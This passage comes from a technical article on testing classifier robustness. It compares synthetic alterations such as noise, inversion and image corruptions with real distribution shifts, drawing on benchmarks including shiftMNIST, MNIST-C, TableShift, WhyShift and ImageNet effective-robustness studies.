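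Failures also built up differently under the two shifts. They accumulated gradually under snow, but many networks failed abruptly at one severity of the cartoon style. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that a network may switch to predicting "comic book", which is an ImageNet class and not obviously a wrong label for a dog drawn in a comic style.

### Testing for a suspected shortcut

Some tests target one feature that a classifier may rely on too much. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built shiftMNIST for this purpose by adding an easy cue to the training images that no longer predicts the digit in the test. In one version, the cue is the position of a single pixel near the left border, and the test images lack that pixel. In the other, each digit has its own type of background texture in training and a random type in the test.

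| Network and training | Pixel cue: error in training | Pixel cue: error in the test | Texture cue: error in training | Texture cue: error in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary loss | 0.00% | 73.80% | 0.00% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, ordinary loss | 0.00% | 57.09% | 0.18% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 0.02% | 34.73% | 0.53% | 59.99% |

Random guessing gives an error of about 90%, so in the texture version the ResNet had learned almost nothing about the digits' shapes. The three networks performed almost identically on data with the cue, but removing one pixel separated them by up to 39 points.

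The new loss is meant to stop a network from ignoring useful information. An invertible network keeps all the information in its input, but its prediction uses only part of its output. During training, a second classifier learns to predict the digit from the unused part, and the main network is penalized when that classifier succeeds. Jacobsen and colleagues report an improvement of up to 38% over the ResNet, though part of that comes from the different architecture. When both networks are invertible, the new loss lowers the error by 22 points for the pixel cue and 14 for the texture cue.

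A targeted test can find a weakness that a general suite would miss, because few general suites would include removing one particular pixel. But it only detects the weakness the researcher thought to test for. For example, shuffling feature 1 shows that A relies on it, but B gets a perfect result even though it relies entirely on feature 2.

### When training data resemble the test

B is also the best rule when the training data include a copy of every row with feature 1 inverted. In that case, its good result on that inversion shows only that it was trained for this particular fault, since inverting feature 2 still reverses all its predictions.

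The same problem arises when researchers train networks on altered images, called augmentation, and test them on similar ones. Training with patches of noise gave a network a clear advantage over an ordinary one on ImageNet-C, which includes several kinds of noise, but very little advantage on Mintun and colleagues' own set of altered images.

Mu and Gilmer compared their ordinary network's accuracy on alterations it had and had not been trained on. After further training on any one MNIST-C alteration, it was at least 98.5% accurate on that alteration. When they instead trained it on 30 of their 31 candidate alterations and tested it on the one left out, its mean accuracy over the 15 published alterations rose only from 90.7% to 92.2%.

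The whole gain comes from translation. Accuracy on translated digits rose from 56.3% to 87.4%, possibly because other alterations also change where the strokes lie. Mean accuracy on the other alterations fell slightly, from 93.1% to 92.5%. Accuracy on stripe, which inverts a vertical band of the image, dropped from 91.5% to 75.4%, even though the training data included fully inverted digits.

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on distorted photographs outperformed people on the distortions used in training but did poorly on others. Training on one kind of noise did not make the networks robust to another kind that looks much the same to a person.

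One way to check for this is to train a second model without the overlapping augmentations. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) did this with a classifier that finds products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. For their tests, they darkened the photographs by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrank the scene by 5%, 10% or 15%. They had trained the full version of the classifier with similar changes and the second version without them.

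The table shows AUC, with faulty products as the positive class. Each test in the middle column uses a single alteration. In the last column, each photograph randomly receives one of the six alterations or none, and one AUC is calculated across all the photographs.

| Method | Unaltered photographs | One alteration at a time, averaged | Mixed alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, full training | 94.9% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
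| Classifier, no overlapping augmentation | 93.2% | 92.8% | 92.5% |
| CSAD | 97.7% | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 85.6% | 62.3% |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 77.5% | 73.9% |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 68.3% | 65.7% |

The overlapping augmentations raised performance by 1.7 points on unaltered photographs and 1.6 points on the mixed test. The versions trained with and without them both score less than a point lower on the mixed test than on unaltered photographs, so familiarity with the test alterations does not explain why the classifier is stable. Other augmentations that both versions received, such as blur and noise, could still explain some of that stability. Efe and Temizel tested the four rival methods using their developers' published weights and did not retrain them with the same augmentations.

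The ranking of the rival methods also depends on how the test combines its conditions. CSAD is the best of the four on unaltered photographs, SALAD when each test uses one alteration, and LogSAD when the test mixes them. SALAD still separates faulty from normal products fairly well among equally dark photographs, but darkness changes its scores, so a dark picture of a normal product can score higher than a bright picture of a faulty one. This matters in a factory that applies one threshold to every photograph. If the factory set a separate threshold for each lighting condition, the single-alteration tests would be the better guide, though SALAD has an advantage in them because part of its input came from the unaltered photographs.

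### The case for fixed suites

These reversals are a reason not to trust a single average, but fixed sets of synthetic alterations have advantages. Researchers know exactly what changed, so they know the cause of a fall in accuracy. They can also change one thing at a time and increase it in steps. Real photographs taken in bad weather, however, can also differ in quality, size and noise, and Dünkel and colleagues suspect that such differences explain part of the accuracy their network lost on a set of these photographs.

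Tests on fixed suites are also easy to repeat. Mu and Gilmer published the altered digits, so researchers can test every later classifier on the same images, and a better search for attacks can't make the scores obsolete. They contrast this with adversarial robustness, where stronger attacks have repeatedly overturned published results.

Once researchers know which alterations are on the fixed list, they can train on them or on similar ones, and Mu and Gilmer warn that the benchmark then loses its meaning. Choosing the list can also favour some classifiers. Mu and Gilmer selected alterations and set their severities partly by how convolutional networks failed, so they might have chosen a different set if they had used another kind of classifier. Dünkel and colleagues object that simple alterations often miss the changes that occur in practice. Their generated pictures are closer to real scenes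 but harder to control, because the generator may change other things when it adds snow.

An equal average also treats every alteration as equally common, which is rarely true in deployment. If the only fault is that feature 1 is sometimes inverted, A is the better choice until this happens in more than about 16% of cases. B would score higher on a test suite that weights clean and inverted data equally, but a user who sees inversion in 1% of cases would lose more than 13 points of accuracy by choosing B over A. Separate results for each alteration let users apply their own weights.

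## Whether synthetic shifts predict behaviour on real ones

Weighting alterations by how often they occur works only if the test suite includes the changes that happen in practice. A classifier used in another hospital, region or year usually receives data about different people, and no formula can convert the old rows into the new ones.

### What changes between real tables

Real shifts often change the class proportions, but permutation, inversion, noise and warping cannot, because they keep every test row and its label. In the earlier example of a single feature with class means 0 and 2, 10% of patients belong to the class with mean 2, and the best threshold, 2.10, gives an accuracy of 93.0%. At a hospital where the two classes are equally common, the accuracy of this threshold falls to 72.1%, even though the patients within each class look the same as before. Lowering the threshold to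 1 would raise it to 84.1%.

A real shift can also introduce a subgroup that the training data lack, such as the patients of a new clinic. Their features may be distributed differently, relate differently to the label, or both.

Missing variables cause a less visible change. Suppose the table in the four-feature example omits feature 1. Among examples with x₂ = −1, 12% belong to the positive class. In a region where x₁ is always above zero, that share is 85%, because values above zero are 43 times as common in the positive class as in the negative one. The relationship between the recorded features and the label differs in the new region, even though the relationship between all four features and the label is the same. A classifier that predicts the sign of x₂ still scores 84.1% there, while one that always predicts the positive class would score 97.7%.

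The relationship between the features and the label can also change directly, as when people with the same job and working hours earn a different income in another state. An invertible synthetic alteration changes this relationship too, but retraining could recover the clean accuracy. Retraining cannot do so if a real change has made the features less informative about the label, as may happen.

### TableShift and WhyShift

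Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 real two-class tasks. For each task they held out a domain, such as a region or a group of schools, and compared accuracy there with accuracy on unused examples from the training domains. The table shows the change in accuracy on six of the tasks for whichever of two tuned boosted-tree methods, XGBoost or LightGBM, performed better.

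| Task | Prediction | What differs in the shifted test | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | Whether a pupil's next answer is correct | School | −34.49 |
| HELOC | Whether a borrower repays a home equity loan | Estimated credit risk | −22.58 |
| Hospital Readmission | Whether a diabetic patient returns within 30 days | Source of admission | −5.94 |
| Childhood Lead | Whether a child has high blood lead | Poverty level | −5.12 |
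| Voting | Whether a person voted for US president | Region | −2.58 |
| Income | Whether a worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | −1.25 |

Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a statistically significant change, so these figures say little about how harmful a typical shift is.

Across 19 methods and all 15 tasks, accuracy inside the training domains had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy outside them. No method consistently beat boosted trees. Methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap between the two accuracies mainly by lowering accuracy inside the training domains.

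The size of the gap correlated at about 0.7 with the change in class proportions. Together with accuracy inside the training domains, that change explained 99% of the variance in accuracy outside them. However, the 15 tasks provide only 15 values for the change in proportions, no matter how many models the researchers train, and four of those values are much larger than the rest.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used the WhyShift benchmark to test 86,000 model configurations on five tabular datasets. They found that the most common shifts were changes in p(y | x), the relationship between features and label. In 169 pairs of training and test populations, accuracy fell by more than eight points, and they attribute 80% of these falls mainly to changes in p(y | x). Under such shifts, accuracy in the training population did not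 reliably predict accuracy in the new one.

Gardner and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relation between their measure of change in the link between features and label and the size of the gap. The two studies use different data, but part of the disagreement may come from how they divide a shift into components. If 90% of examples in the four-feature example become positive, the odds of the positive class rise from exp(4x₁ + 2x₂) to 9·exp(4x₁ + 2x₂). This changes both the class proportions and p(y | x), so a researcher can describe the shift as a change in either.

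For shifts over time, Yandex's *TabReD* (2025) provides eight datasets from industrial systems and competitions, each with a test period later than the training period. Some methods that do well on standard benchmarks do worse on these.

### Foundation models on three real shifts

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested nine pretrained tabular networks on three TableShift tasks in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (July 2026). They call this the first evaluation of its kind, although *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) had already tested one of the models.

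Loza and colleagues ran each model with its default settings, repeated the experiments with five random seeds and measured AUC.

| Dataset | Features | Training rows | Test rows inside the training distribution | Test rows outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 38 | 2,220 | 278 | 6,914 |
| Childhood Lead | 17 | 11,807 | 1,476 | 11,466 |
| Voting | 380 | 37,548 | 4,694 | 23,103 |

Inside the training distribution, AUC ranged from 0.70 to 0.74 on HELOC. On Voting, every reported model except Mitra scored between 0.88 and 0.90. Performance was generally lower outside the training distribution, with the largest drop on Childhood Lead and the smallest on Voting. The next table groups the models by the study's classification of their pretraining data.

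| Pretraining data | Models | Median AUC outside the training distribution | Mean fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Four versions of TabPFN, and TabFM | about 0.78 | about 0.019 |
| Mixed | Mitra | about 0.775 | about 0.015 |
| Synthetic | Two versions of TabICL, and LimiX | about 0.77 | about 0.012 |

These groups are a poor basis for comparing real with synthetic pretraining. The study itself describes TabFM as trained on synthetic tables, and Perciballi and colleagues say the same of TabPFN. Mitra's mixture combines two kinds of synthetic generator. TabFM and LimiX also have no results on Voting, the dataset with the smallest fall, which probably raises the average fall for their groups.

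The differences are also small. An AUC of 0.72 measured on 278 HELOC rows has a standard error of about 0.03 even if the classes are balanced, and a larger one if they are not.

AUC hides one of the main effects in TableShift. It compares random positive examples with random negative ones, so a change in class proportions alone cannot alter it. The boosted trees lost 22.58 points of accuracy on HELOC, whereas the foundation models' reported AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 across all three datasets. The models differ, but we would expect this pattern if changed proportions cause much of the loss on HELOC. In that case, the shift would have little effect on a bank that only ranks borrowers but could have a large effect on one that approves loans at a fixed threshold.

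Loza and colleagues' study of test-time augmentation, in which they turned table rows into images, allows a direct comparison of real and synthetic shifts. On the Voting dataset, moving to the Southern states hardly changed AUC, but solarising the images lowered it sharply for several encodings in both regions. A classifier could therefore fail the synthetic test and still cope with the real shift.

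On HELOC, the real shift lowered AUC by 0.05 to 0.10 for nearly every technique. Averaging predictions over many mildly altered images gave the highest and most stable results there. The averages used up to 17 versions of each image, so the comparison with single harsh alterations is uneven here too.

### Alterations that imitate a laboratory

Synthetic shifts should be more informative when they copy a known fault. Perciballi and colleagues tried this in June 2026 with data on gut bacteria, where each row gives the share of every species in one person's sample. Most entries are zero, either because the species is absent or because the laboratory missed it. The researchers tested four foundation models and two tree-based methods (random forests and XGBoost), altering only the test rows.

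| Alteration | What it imitates | Largest reported loss in AUC (points) | Notable gain in AUC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove common species | A protocol that does not record them | 13, TabDPT on bowel disease | 7.4 on average, random forest on diabetes in European women |
| Turn small values into zeros | Less sensitive measurement | 12.1, ContextTab on obesity | 19.7, TabDPT on diabetes in European women |
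| Fill zeros with values from other samples | More sensitive measurement | 32.1, TabDPT on cirrhosis | None |

TabDPT's results moved in opposite directions depending on whether zeros became more or less common, which a single score for "robustness to measurement effects" would hide. Perciballi and colleagues suggest that TabDPT finds relevant labelled examples more easily when the test rows contain many zeros.

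The researchers conclude that protecting the most informative species is not enough to keep predictions stable, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They chose which species to protect by removing the top-ranked ones in turn for as long as a random forest's AUC stayed within three points of its original value. The remaining species, which could be altered, were therefore enough to predict almost as well as the full set, so altering them may have destroyed a lot of useful information.

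The protected values also changed, because the researchers rescaled every row after each alteration so that its shares again added up to 1. If the removed species had made up half of a sample, every remaining share doubled.

The most harmful alteration is also not fully realistic, as Perciballi and colleagues acknowledge. Species that a laboratory missed would probably have values just above the detection limit, but the filled-in values came from the whole observed range. Their data include two separate groups of cirrhosis patients, but they cross-validated only within each group. Training on one group and testing on the other could have provided a real shift for comparison.

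### Synthetic tables matched to a real target

Deeva, Amerkhanova and Kropacheva try to predict real performance more directly in *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts*, a workshop paper from ITMO University. A meta-feature is a number that summarises a whole table, such as the mutual information between its features and the label, which measures how much the features reveal about the label. They use an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly changes a synthetic dataset and keeps the versions whose meta-features are closest to those of the real target.

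Deeva and colleagues report that performance on the synthetic data "strongly correlated" with performance on the real target, but their poster gives no coefficient. The figures below are calculated from the poster's F1 scores for four training methods on two datasets.

| Dataset | Meta-features matched | Correlation across the four methods | Average error in predicted F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
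| Electricity | 2 | 0.12 | 2.6 |
| Electricity | 3 | −0.20 | 3.2 |
| California | 2 | 0.50 | 7.0 |
| California | 3 | −0.82 | 10.8 |

Four methods are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but these numbers do not support a strong one within either dataset. The correlation pooled across both datasets is 0.81 with two meta-features, mostly because all methods score higher on California than on Electricity. It falls to about zero with three meta-features.

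The synthetic data did better at predicting the general level of performance. A random split of the original Electricity data overestimated F1 on the target by 18.2 points on average, while the synthetic data was off by about three points. On California, a random split had an average error of 10.8 points, so matching three meta-features did not improve on it.

The method also needs information about the target. Calculating the mutual information between features and label requires labelled target data, and anyone with that data can measure the classifier's performance directly. Matching is more useful when another organisation can share summary statistics but not individual records.

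### Effective robustness on ImageNet

The largest comparisons of synthetic and real shifts use photographs. Their main difficulty is that classifiers with higher clean accuracy usually have higher shifted accuracy too, so a classifier can do well under both kinds of shift simply because it is more accurate in general. In 2020, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness to separate the two effects:

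effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(clean accuracy).

Here β is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary classifier with the same clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated it by fitting a trend to 78 networks trained on ImageNet without special robustness methods. Suppose the trend predicts 70% shifted accuracy for networks with 80% clean accuracy, and 80% for those with 90%. A network with 80% clean accuracy and 75% shifted accuracy then has an effective robustness of +5 points. One with 90% clean accuracy and 76% shifted accuracy has an effective robustness of −4 points, even though its shifted accuracy is one point higher.

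"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. The real shifts included ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. The paper measured effective robustness, which is accuracy under a shift beyond what a network's accuracy on the original test set predicts. Among networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with average effective robustness to synthetic corruptions such as noise and blur, so the latter explained about 6% of the variation. The correlation with effective robustness to adversarial attacks was −0.05.

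This result concerns averages over many corruptions. Some individual corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors, but none was consistently good. Training on these two did not produce much robustness to new datasets. Training on synthetic distortions did help on real shifts in some cases. DeepAugment, which trains on synthetically distorted images, was combined with another augmentation method and had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

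In 2022, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues extended the question beyond ImageNet in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and evaluated them on 172 pairs of ordinary and shifted image datasets. Error on synthetic corruptions correlated strongly with error under real shifts, but it barely improved the prediction once they accounted for clean accuracy. The best predictor was accuracy on other real shifted datasets.

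The trend between clean and shifted accuracy appeared for only some of the pairs. In others, networks with almost the same clean accuracy had very different shifted accuracies, or all the networks failed. Wenzel and colleagues never found a pair where higher clean accuracy systematically went with lower shifted accuracy. They did find that corruption tests predicted real performance better for networks trained on sketches or other artificial images and tested on real ones. The tests also gave better information about calibration under real shifts than clean data did.

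In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) sought a compromise between control and realism. They used an image generator, as Dünkel and colleagues did in CNS-Bench, but set the severity of the shift by how much the generator's random inputs overlapped between the training and test sets. Accuracy fell steadily as the overlap shrank, even when people could hardly see a difference in the images. Training on randomly altered images helped, but a drop of about ten points remained. The method assumes that the relationship between images and labels stays fixed, so it leaves out changes in that relationship, which Liu and colleagues found to be the most common type of shift in tabular data.

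### From ImageNet to digits and small tables

Accounting for clean accuracy makes sense for any dataset, but effective robustness is hard to measure on small ones. The networks trained on extra data that Taori and colleagues highlight gained only one or two points on new datasets. On 36 Wine rows, 90% accuracy has a standard error of five points. MNIST has enough test images to detect a one-point gain, but good classifiers cluster so closely around 99% clean accuracy that a trend fitted to them would be unreliable.

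Handwritten digits resemble ImageNet in that the label stays the same when the image changes, as when a different person writes a 7. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that image shifts mostly change the inputs because people label images consistently, while in tables, missing variables and hidden causes often change the relationship between inputs and label. The weak relation between synthetic and real robustness on ImageNet therefore gives no reason to expect a stronger one in tables, where synthetic alterations leave out more of what changes. The correlation of 0.24 describes one collection of image networks and is not an estimate for decision trees on Wine.

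The value of real shifted data probably carries over, because testing on such data does not require knowing which kind of shift has occurred. If a classifier is right for 85% of patients at a new hospital, a random sample of 200 labelled patients from that hospital estimates its accuracy with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A test that adds noise to the old hospital's patient data can have a much smaller standard error and still miss the effect of a change in how common the disease is.
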